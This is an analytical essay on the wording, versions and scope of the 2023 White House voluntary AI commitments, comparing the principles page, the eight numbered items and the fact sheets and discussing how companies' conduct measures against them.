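# The 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments: Text and Structure

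## The document, its two versions and its three principles

The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that sixteen technology companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. They cover, among other things, how companies test powerful AI models, protect them from theft, label their output and report on their risks. The White House published the original text on July 21, 2023 in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a document of a few pages. Seven companies joined that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House later revised the text, and eight more companies joined under the new version on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on July 26, 2024.

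Neither published version of the commitments bears a signature or a list of signatories, although people usually say that the companies "signed" them. The companies' names come from White House press statements. The July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names the companies for that month and also summarises the eight promises in different words.

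The administration wanted something in place before Congress could pass a law. Heavy investment in generative AI (software that produces text, images and other media) had raised concerns about deception and disinformation, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility to make safe products. A second meeting, held at the companies' request, dealt with cybersecurity. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that government had failed to foresee the harm from social media and that "we cannot chase this technology", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Zients did not think promises would be enough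 and told NPR, "We do need legislation," in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

It is less clear who wrote the text than who published it. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", then praises the president for bringing the industry together "to hammer out concrete steps". OpenAI described the process as "coordinated by the White House". Both accounts are consistent with officials drafting the text and companies negotiating it, but neither company disclosed who proposed which sentence. Officials also consulted twenty foreign governments.

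### The July document in order

The July text begins with a principles page, in which the White House wrote about the companies in the third person and described its own plans. The page opens with two short paragraphs on the "enormous promise and great risk" of AI, followed by three principles: safety, security and trust. Each principle starts with "Companies have a duty to". At the end of the page, the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and announced more executive action, work on bipartisan legislation and an international code of conduct.

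The list of commitments begins under a new heading, "Voluntary AI Commitments", where the companies become the subject. The text is still in the third person and never uses "we", but the verbs are now "commit", "agree" and "will". A four-sentence preamble introduces "a list of commitments that companies are making". Its second sentence places the commitments alongside existing law, and the third covers how long the companies intend to keep them. The fourth leaves individual companies free to promise more, which Microsoft did at once, pledging, for example, to advocate for a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

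The scope clause comes next. It is a single sentence that limits the commitments, wherever they mention particular models, to generative models more powerful than the current "industry frontier". The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. In July 2023 the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien considered this focus one of the most notable things about the announcement and judged it among the White House's most explicit calls for managing such systems.

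The eight numbered items follow under three headings that repeat the names of the principles:

- **Safety:** red-teaming (item 1) and sharing information about risks (item 2).
- **Security:** protecting model weights (item 3) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws (item 4).
- **Trust:** marking AI-generated audio and visual content (item 5), public reports on models (item 6), research on societal risks (item 7) and the use of AI on society's greatest challenges (item 8).

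Each item has a headline promise followed by an explanation, usually a single paragraph. All eight explanations start with the phrase "Companies making this commitment". The White House announced all eight items for every company, and Microsoft wrote that it was endorsing all of them, although the phrase read literally would let a company accept some and decline others. In six of the explanations, the next verb is "understand", "recognize" or "acknowledge", and what the companies undertake to do comes later in the paragraph. Quoting only the first sentence can therefore leave out the promise.

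The drafters left two terms in the list undefined. One is red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. WilmerHale describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to develop ways of preventing them. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term more broadly. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House’s Executive Order*, the order's definition covers structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, whether or not the testers imitate an attacker. The order came after both versions of the commitments, so it cannot establish what the companies had in mind when they agreed to item 1.

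Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, which is why theft is a concern. WilmerHale calls them "mathematical instructions," but FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* describes them more accurately as "numerical parameters."

### Duties on the first page, promises in the list

The principles page is a poor summary of the list, although the two share three headings. On several points, the White House stated a duty in the principles that no company took on in the list.

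The principles page and the list differ on publishing test results. Under safety, the principles page has companies testing their systems, assessing biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, "and making the results of those assessments public", with no exception. The nearest promise in the list is item 6, under which companies publish reports on significant new models. These reports should cover safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The text names nobody other than the company to judge what is responsible. Item 1 also promises public disclosure, but of "red-teaming and safety procedures", that is, how a company tests its models, so the results of the tests fall under item 6 and its exception.

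The principle of trust also goes further than the commitments on bias. According to the page, trust "means ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination", which is a duty about outcomes. In item 7 the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, including how to avoid harmful bias, and they "recognize the importance" of avoiding it. Item 6 adds that their reports should discuss a model's effects on fairness, but the companies do not promise an unbiased model.

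Smaller differences run through the rest of the document.

| Subject | Principles page | Commitments list |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | "Products" and "AI systems", without limit | Where an item mentions particular models, only those beyond the frontier |
| Timing of tests | Before the public gets the product | A testing regime for major public releases, with no stated deadline |
| Audio and images | Users can easily tell original material from altered or AI-generated material | Companies mark what their own in-scope systems generate |
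| Sharing of best practices | Under security | Under safety |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | No mention | Item 4 |

The last row runs the other way: here the companies promised something specific that the principles page lacks.

The distinction between the White House's principles and the companies' promises matters when quoting the document, because a company can fall short of a principle without breaking a promise. For example, if a company tests a new model, finds that it gives real help with a biological weapon and keeps the details to itself, it has fallen short of the duty on the principles page. But it may well have kept its promise, since item 6 allows it to withhold such details. Similarly, if a company funds research on bias, describes its model's biases in a public report and releases the model anyway, a critic can criticize it for not meeting the White House's standard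 on bias, but would be wrong to say it broke a promise.

There is a case for reading the two parts together. They appear in one document, and the White House wrote that the commitments "underscore" the three principles. Microsoft described the commitments as guided by "the enduring principles of safety, security, and trust". In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden went further and presented the publication of test results and "rooting out bias and discrimination" as obligations of the companies while announcing what they had agreed to.

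The case against treating the text under the principles as company promises is stronger. A company can endorse trust as a principle without promising everything the government wrote under it. The preamble introduces the commitments with the words "The following is a list", and the principles page comes before that sentence. When OpenAI republished the commitments on its own site, it left out the principles page. Microsoft's separate list of extra pledges is weaker evidence for the same view. For high-risk systems, Microsoft (2023) promised to share summaries of its red-team testing "with key stakeholders as appropriate", a much narrower group than the public. That pledge added to item 6 rather than replacing it, but it would be an odd promise if Microsoft believed it already owed everyone the results.

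Commentators have nonetheless confused the three principles with the eight commitments. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* says the companies "agreed to ensure AI products are safe before public release", which presents the duty of safety as a pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same mistake in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough study of how companies behaved afterwards, when they wrote that signatories "will uphold three duties". This doesn't affect their results, because they scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. WilmerHale's briefing is a better model for quotation because it attributes the three principles to the White House and then covers the eight commitments separately.

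### What changed in September

The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has no principles page and starts with the preamble to the list. Safety, security and trust remain as headings over the same eight items, in the same groups of two, two and four, but this version omits the sentences about duty. The text that Adobe, IBM and the other six second-round companies joined therefore contains no statement that companies must publish every assessment or ensure that AI does not promote bias. The White House did, however, repeat in its September fact sheet that the three principles "must be fundamental to the future of AI".

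The drafters also changed the preamble in two places. In July the companies' aim was the safe, secure and transparent development and use of "AI technology". In September "AI technology" became "generative AI (foundation) model technology". A foundation model is a large model, trained on a huge body of data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The new phrase is narrower, though perhaps not by much in practice, because the July scope clause already covered only generative models and the July preamble mentioned a "generative AI legal and policy regime".

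The other, more important change is a new sentence recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI and in finished AI systems. It adds that how a company manages risk under each commitment "is specific to the capabilities of each AI system". The White House gave no reason for the addition. The most likely reason is that the companies in the second group do quite different things. Wang and colleagues later objected that some of the sixteen largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for them. Such a company could cite the September sentence in response. But the sentence does not assign roles or identify any item that a company in a given role may set aside, so an outsider still cannot tell from the text how much of item 3 a company that trains no models has to carry out.

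The later version's scope clause compares models with each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's best. The later version also adds three qualifying phrases to items 1 and 2. Items 3 to 8 are the same in both versions.

The differences between the two versions were hard to notice at the time. In its September fact sheet, the White House referred to a "second round" of commitments without mentioning that the wording had changed. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the new pledges as "mirroring" those of July, which is fair for the eight headlines but wrong for the text that frames them. Even Wang and colleagues, who set the two scope clauses side by side, mixed the versions. They introduced the commitments of all fifteen 2023 companies with the phrase about foundation models, which appears only in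 the September text, and in the next sentence ascribed "three duties" to them, although the word "duty" appears only in the July text. A careful quotation therefore needs the version's date as well as the document's name.

### Which text Apple joined

Nobody has supplied that date for Apple. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that Apple "has signed onto the voluntary commitments" that fifteen companies had made the year before. Those companies had joined under two different texts, and the White House did not specify which one Apple signed. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, explained the timing by calling the move "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products that Apple had presented that June.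 Neither Buchanan nor FedScoop's report identified a version.

Two press reports offer weak and conflicting evidence about which version Apple signed. TechRepublic's *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* dates the commitments to September 2023, which would fit the September text but looks more like an oversight about July. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Adopt Voluntary AI Safeguards Established by Biden* (2024) refers to "principles" that call on companies to share test results transparently, which is closest to the July principles page. The September text seems more likely because it was later and the White House had already used it for companies outside the first group, but this is a guess. The version determines whether a new Apple model had to surpass the best in the industry before the model-specific promises applied to it, or only the best Apple had made so far.

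## The eight commitments, clause by clause

In most of the eight commitments, the headline is broader than the explanation beneath it, so the explanation is the better guide to what a company promised. Several items apply only to models "within scope", which roughly means models more powerful than the current frontier.

### Red-teaming (item 1)

Companies promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major public releases of new models within scope. In July 2023 the White House listed five areas that must receive "significant attention":

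- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or obtain
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although Wang and colleagues included them in their summary. Companies also promise to support research on testing, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and resistance to misuse. Finally, they promise to publish their testing and safety procedures.

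The words "major", "public" and "new" narrow the promise. It excludes models that a company uses only internally and probably modest updates too, though the drafters did not define "major". The regime must draw on "independent domain experts", meaning outside specialists in fields such as biology, but the company chooses the experts and decides how much access they get. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments call for outside oversight without specifying who will do it.

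Item 1 sets no minimum amount of testing either. In 2024 OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in one week, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower called the process a failure, but a week of testing does not in itself break item 1. The list of risk areas gives critics a stronger basis for complaint. Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. It is hard to see how a company can give "significant attention" to self-replication without testing for it, but Meta's defense is arguable.

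Item 1's most important omission is that it doesn't tie the decision to release a model to its test results. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies did not promise to brief senior staff on the results before a go/no-go decision. The companies also did not promise to let outside experts test the final version of a model, rather than an earlier one that might still change in training. A company could therefore discover a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept item 1. The item sets no deadline for the tests, though item 6 mentions adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which makes sense only if some testing comes before release.

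The White House added two qualifiers in September. Companies now had to give the five areas significant attention only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case". This makes sense for an image generator, which is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen. It is riskier for a general-purpose model, because a company may need to test for a capability to find out whether it is relevant. The other qualifier is "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". It appears in the sentence about why red-teaming matters, before the promise itself, so its effect is uncertain. A company could cite it to justify keeping outside testers away from customer data.

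### Information sharing (item 2)

Under item 2, companies promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Establishing or joining a forum is the only concrete step. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards, but companies don't promise to share any specific information, and the headline commits them only to "work toward" sharing.

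Four of the first seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took that step five days after the July announcement by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ee and O'Brien thought the launch lent weight to the commitments, and that the White House's endorsement might ease worries about antitrust law limiting cooperation on safety. They also noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

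Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen companies with belonging to a forum, but only seven with belonging to one that shared information on risks. Meta had claimed to keep the commitment in item 2 by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Their test is reasonable given the item's purpose, but it is stricter than the wording, which does not require the information to be confidential.

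Companies also "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, objected that this leaves consultation with civil society to the companies' discretion. Engagement with governments is also left to their discretion, and the commitments include no duty to notify officials when a model turns out to be dangerous.

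In September the White House also added the phrase about privacy laws and contracts here, where it applies to what the forum "can" do. The forum already had no obligation to share anything, so the addition mostly reassures companies with confidentiality agreements.

### Protecting model weights (item 3)

Item 3 is the firmest of the eight. In its headline, companies commit only to "invest" in safeguards, but the explanation has three specific requirements. Companies must limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to identify employees or contractors who might steal or leak them, and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

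The insider-threat programme has to match the protection that a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The drafters named no security standard, so a company that guards its secrets badly has a weaker obligation. Companies do have commercial reasons to take security seriously. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the cost of training a frontier system at tens of millions of dollars.

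The promise covers only unreleased weights. Weights count as unreleased even if the public can use the model through a website, as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. Once the company publishes them for anyone to download, item 3 no longer applies.

The drafters left open when a company may publish model weights. Ee and O'Brien called this one of the most notable omissions but found it unsurprising because the companies disagreed. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so. Supporters of publication argue that it improves accountability and lets more people look for safety problems. The main argument against it is the risk of misuse. Fist warned that anyone with the weights can use further training (fine-tuning) to restore behaviour that the developer had suppressed. His colleague Paul Scharre noted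 that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models appeared online within a day of its release. This happened in the same week as the White House announcement, so the drafters almost certainly knew of the issue.

### Rewarding outside reports (item 4)

Companies can keep item 4 in two ways. They can establish bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly report weaknesses in systems within scope, "such as unsafe behaviors", or they can include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

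The drafters mentioned unsafe behaviour only in the first option, so it is unclear whether a company that takes the second must pay for reports of what a model does, such as giving dangerous advice, or only for reports of conventional flaws in the software around it. Transformer criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its programme. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the publication that a bounty excluding many such problems "arguably complies with the commitment". Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A bounty that leaves out AI systems altogether does not meet the commitment, and Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit because it had not specified that its programme covered them.

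The companies do not promise to fix the flaws that outsiders report, or to protect those outsiders from legal action for probing a system. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may not report a flaw at all. As Michael Depp observed in the CNAS commentary, each user of a model with public weights also has to patch their own copy, so careless disclosure could alert attackers to a flaw that many users have not yet fixed.

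### Marking AI-generated content (item 5)

Item 5 has the longest list of conditions. Companies "agree to develop robust mechanisms", including watermarks, provenance data or both, for audio and visual content from their publicly available systems within scope. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content that software can recognise, and provenance data is attached to a file to record where it came from. The watermark or provenance data "should include" an identifier for the service or model, but need not identify the user. Companies also promise to develop tools for checking whether a particular piece of content came from their own system, but these need not be available to the public.

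The promise does not cover text. Ee and O'Brien warned that AI-written disinformation therefore remained a concern. They acknowledged technical barriers to watermarking text but could not tell whether these were the reason it was left out. Caleb Withers of CNAS called the omission a "missed opportunity" because the most powerful systems were generally text-based, though he conceded that paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark. Google later went further than item 5 by including text in its watermarking tool, SynthID, according to Miller's 2024 article *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*.

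The duty to mark content applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the text sets no date for developing it. Morar and Trivedi wanted target dates for this reason. A company that never finished its watermark would eventually break the promise to develop one, but until then it could keep launching image generators with unmarked output. Because the headline commitment is to "develop and deploy", a company that built a watermark and never used it would struggle to argue that it had kept the commitment.

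Item 5 also exempts audiovisual content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content designed to be easily recognised as the work of the company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. A cartoon would usually qualify for the first exemption. The drafters did not specify who must be able to tell such content from reality easily, which matters for images that fool only some people.

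### Public reports (item 6)

Companies promise to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Under the headline, these reports cover a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. According to the explanation, they "should include" safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests. The reports also cover the procedures that item 1 requires companies to disclose.

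Item 6 doesn't define "significant," just as item 1 doesn't define "major," and nobody explained whether the two words mean the same thing. Item 6 also sets no deadline or template, and it doesn't require details of training data. Miller reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had stopped publishing such details for its newer models.

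The exception for information that is not "responsible to publicly disclose" appears in a parenthesis about safety evaluations. The results of adversarial testing come later in the same sentence without any exception, so a strict reader could conclude that companies must publish those results in full. The drafters probably did not intend this, because an adversarial test for help with biological weapons is also a safety evaluation, and its details may be the most dangerous in the report. Still, a company that published no adversarial results at all would struggle to use the exception to justify that.

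In practice, the White House accepted the industry's existing format. Buchanan, the White House adviser, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" this promise by publishing model cards or transparency reports, which describe how a model was tested and how it performed on various tasks. But EPIC's Grant Fergusson told Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for.

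### Societal risks and great challenges (items 7 and 8)

In the headline of item 7, companies promise to "prioritize research on societal risks", including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. In the explanation, they "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks proactively. The explanation does not name any specific study, budget or team.

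Wang and colleagues considered this the clearest example of vagueness in the document. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Item 7 offers no way to weigh one fact against the other. A breach over staffing would be almost as hard to prove. According to Miller, David Evan Harris told a Senate committee in 2024 that the two teams he had worked on at Meta, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI, no longer existed, but Meta could reply that it had empowered other teams.

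Item 8 is the only commitment to do more with AI. Companies "agree to support research and development" of frontier systems that can help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The item's headline is stronger, committing them to "develop and deploy" such systems. Companies also agree to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

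The commitment doesn't specify an amount of support, so ordinary business can count. When Miller asked for updates, Amazon cited the drug company Gilead's use of Amazon technology to design and analyse studies. Wang and colleagues found no company with enough public evidence of having kept the promise to help citizens understand AI, though that promise looks just as easy to keep.

### How firm the wording is

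The strength of a promise depends partly on its verb. The table lists the wording from firmest to weakest. The phrase "as appropriate" can weaken any verb it accompanies.

| Wording | Example | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|
| "will" | Item 3: "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property | To act as described |
| "commit to" | Item 2: "commit to establish or join a forum" | To do it, usually with no date |
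| "agree to support" | Item 8: research on AI for society's greatest challenges | To help, by any amount |
| "should include" | Item 6: contents of public reports | To meet an expectation, with some room to depart from it |
| "can facilitate" | Item 2: a forum's sharing of risk information | Nothing |
| "as appropriate" | Item 2: engagement with governments and civil society | To judge for itself when to act |

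"Will" and "commit to" differ little, and the words that follow them often matter more. An outsider can check whether companies that "commit to establish or join a forum" have done so, but not whether companies that "commit generally to empowering" teams have. Similarly, "as appropriate" at the end of the sentence weakens "will engage closely."

### Where the fact sheet promises more

Most of these limits disappeared when the White House summarised the commitments in its July fact sheet.

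| Subject | July fact sheet | Commitments list |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests of AI systems "before their release" | A testing regime for major public releases within scope |
| Model weights | Release "only when intended and when security risks are considered" | No rule on intentional release |
| Reported flaws | A reporting mechanism lets companies find and fix them "quickly" | Rewards for reporting, with no duty to fix |
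| AI-generated content | Users "know when content is AI generated" | Audio and visual content only, with exemptions |
| Public reports | Reports on companies' "AI systems" | Reports on significant releases within scope |
| Societal risks | "Rolling out AI that mitigates them" | Research and general efforts |

The line about weights adds less than it seems to. The White House wrote that the companies "agree that it is vital" to release weights only on those terms, which is closer to a shared opinion than a promise. Any release a company chooses to make is also "intended". Scharre called the line "a gaping hole" in the commitments because less responsible actors can easily remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Ee and O'Brien attributed "only when intended" to the commitment itself, although the phrase appears only in the fact sheet. Their criticism still holds, because neither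 document explains how a company should decide whether to release weights.

The difference on AI-generated content is larger. Someone who read only the fact sheet would expect chatbots to mark their text. News coverage spread this broader version. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reported that companies had committed to outside testing before public release and to labelling AI-generated content clearly. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), repeated the broader promises almost word for word for the second group of companies.

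The list is better evidence than the fact sheet of what the companies agreed to. It contains the detailed terms, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduced it in full while only linking to the fact sheet. The fact sheet shows how the government wanted the public to understand the deal. Critics can fairly fault the White House for overselling the deal, but a company that leaves its chatbot's text unmarked has not broken item 5.

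### The case for flexible wording

White House officials admitted that some commitments lacked specificity, according to Diamond. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, defended them as a "bridge" to regulation and said the administration had moved quickly because the technology was advancing fast. ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), a statement from a technology-policy think tank, similarly argued that officials can write and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. The only revision, in September, loosened items 1 and 2.

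The better argument for flexibility is that nobody knew exactly what to require, so a detailed rule written in July 2023 might have locked in a poor method. Item 1 describes testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Claude 2, surveyed the research literature, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some developers tested once and others in repeated rounds. Some used specialists, while others used crowdworkers with limited time, who tended to return to risks where harmful output was easy to produce. Developers published specific examples of what they had found in only half of the cases.

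The problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability are limited and lack standardisation, and warns that some failures may appear only in real-world use.

But uncertainty about methods does not justify every gap. Feffer and colleagues warned that treating vaguely defined red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They proposed questions that developers could answer whatever method they used, such as who the testers were, what access they had and who is responsible for fixing the problems. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, also favours starting with broad principles while safety practices are immature. It recommends making those principles mandatory, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies follow them, and moving towards specific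 rules over time. The White House commitments were similarly broad but did not include this oversight.

Wang and colleagues argued that a commitment can leave the method open and still state its goal and what would count as evidence of success, with details in an appendix if necessary. Several of the omissions could have been filled that way in 2023. Without any advance in the science of testing, the commitments could have required companies to show executives the red-team results before a launch, cover the model's behavior in bug bounties, and respond to reported flaws.

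## Which models the commitments cover

The July scope clause exempted every model on the market when the first seven companies joined. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House explained this as more powerful than any model already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

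*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the commitments as applying only to "the next generation" of generative models. Tim Fist likewise wrote in his CNAS commentary of July 24, 2023 that the commitments would not cover a new system no more capable than GPT-4, which he considered the best general-purpose system at the time.

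Item 3 promises to guard unreleased model weights, but the exemption oddly leaves GPT-4's weights out of its detailed requirements on access, insider threats and storage. Those requirements apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's weights, and they were an obvious target for thieves. Only the item's headline, which refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" without limit, is broad enough to include them.

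### Which items the clause limits

The words "in scope" or "within scope" appear in items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of both versions. Some of those items also contain promises to which this limit does not apply.

| Item | Wording that brings in the limit | Promises without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "new models within scope" | Supporting research on testing, interpretability and misuse |
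| 3. Model weights | "models in scope" | None in the explanation |
| 4. Outside reports | "systems within scope" | Adding "AI systems" to an existing bug bounty |
| 5. Marking content | "publicly available systems within scope" | Working with industry on a technical framework |
| 6. Public reports | "public releases within scope" | None in the explanation |

Items 2, 7 and 8 have no such wording, so a company has to join a forum, prioritise research on societal risks and support work on great challenges even if it never builds a model beyond the current frontier. Item 8 does refer to "frontier AI systems", but that phrase includes models at the frontier, whereas the scope clause covers only models beyond it.

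Item 1's red-teaming commitment probably doesn't cover small models, even though its headline refers to "models or systems" in general. A critic could argue that a general reference is not a mention of "particular models", so the limit doesn't apply to the headline and a company must test its small models too. This argument is weak because the drafters would have had no reason to restrict the testing regime to models within scope if the headline already covered everything.

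### "Overall more powerful"

Applying the clause requires comparing models, but the commitments don't specify how. They don't name a benchmark (a standard test on which developers compare models), an amount of computing power, or anyone to judge the comparison. Item 1 is also somewhat circular, because a company may have to test a model quite thoroughly to learn whether the commitment to test it thoroughly applies.

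If GPT-4 is the threshold, whether a model exceeds it can depend on the benchmark. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI compared models that run on a single gaming graphics card with the leading models of earlier years. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But on LMArena, which rates models by people's votes between competing answers, Phi-4 scored 1,258 and GPT-4 scored 1,275. Microsoft could therefore argue either way about whether Phi-4 exceeds GPT-4. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks.

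The word "overall" suggests that the commitments cover models with broad capabilities. Fist thought they would probably not apply to narrow-purpose systems that lack GPT-4's range, and Ee and O'Brien likewise took the clause to mean general-purpose models. But narrow models can also be dangerous. Fist's colleague Caleb Withers pointed out in the same commentary that researchers had "inverted" a generative drug-discovery tool and used it to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool can't write an essay or a computer program, so it is hard to call it more powerful overall than GPT-4. Under the commitments, a company could therefore release one without the chemical-weapons testing that item 1 requires for a chatbot more powerful than GPT-4.

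Fist's explanation was that far more organisations can build narrow systems than frontier ones, so securing promises from all the relevant companies would be "near impossible". This is a fair reason not to seek commitments from every developer, but it doesn't justify exempting the specialised models of the companies that did join.

The DALL-E 2 marker offers a way around the problem, though Fist's reading is safer. An image generator isn't more powerful overall than GPT-4 either, so the drafters must have meant readers to compare image generators with each other. By analogy, one could compare a new biology model with the best existing biology models, but the drafters made this allowance only "in the case of image generation."

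Audio is harder to leave out because item 5 expressly covers it, but the scope clause names no audio generator. If a voice-cloning model has to surpass GPT-4 overall, it will never be in scope, and the audio half of item 5's promise on "audio or visual content" will apply only to general-purpose models that also produce sound. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that. The sensible solution is to compare audio generators with each other, although the text does not indicate which one set the standard in 2023.

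Items 4 and 5 are also unclear because they refer to "systems", but the clause defines only models. A system is the finished product, which may combine several models with search, filters and other software. Presumably a system is within scope when it runs on a model within scope. That leaves open the case of a company that makes an older model much more capable by connecting it to new tools. The model is still exempt, even if the product can do things that no product could do in July 2023.

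### When is "current"?

The most important word in the clause is "current", which can be read in two ways. It could refer to the frontier as it stood in July 2023, in which case GPT-4 and the other named models remain the bar for as long as the commitments last. It could also refer to the frontier on the day a company releases a new model, in which case the bar rises as the industry advances.

The named models support the fixed reading, because a list of products would be nearly useless if the standard were about to change. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's November 2023 preview of GPT-4 had a higher LMArena rating (1,314) than the June version (1,275). On a moving reading, the White House's examples would therefore have been out of date in less than four months.

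The moving reading also has some support. The list begins with "e.g.", so the models on it are examples of the frontier, not a definition of it. "Current" in a promise about future conduct can easily mean current at the time of that conduct, and the drafters could have written "as of July 2023" if they wanted a fixed threshold. The moving reading also fits a policy aimed at unfamiliar capabilities, since people know least about how the most capable new model behaves.

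Neither commentator settled which reading is right. Fist's reference to "today's best" system ties the threshold to GPT-4, which is the fixed reading. Davis Wright Tremaine also leaned toward the fixed reading by replacing "e.g." with "which means", turning the examples into a definition, though its phrase "next generation" could describe each new generation in turn. Both were writing about the July announcement, when the two readings covered the same models, so neither had much reason to choose.

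The fixed and moving readings later gave different results for models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released the model, its largest to date, in July 2024. It scores 129.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine results into a single measure of capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, so Llama 3.1 405B was probably in scope on the fixed reading. But Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0, a month earlier. On the moving reading, Llama 3.1 405B therefore fell short by less than a point, which is well within the index's margin of error.

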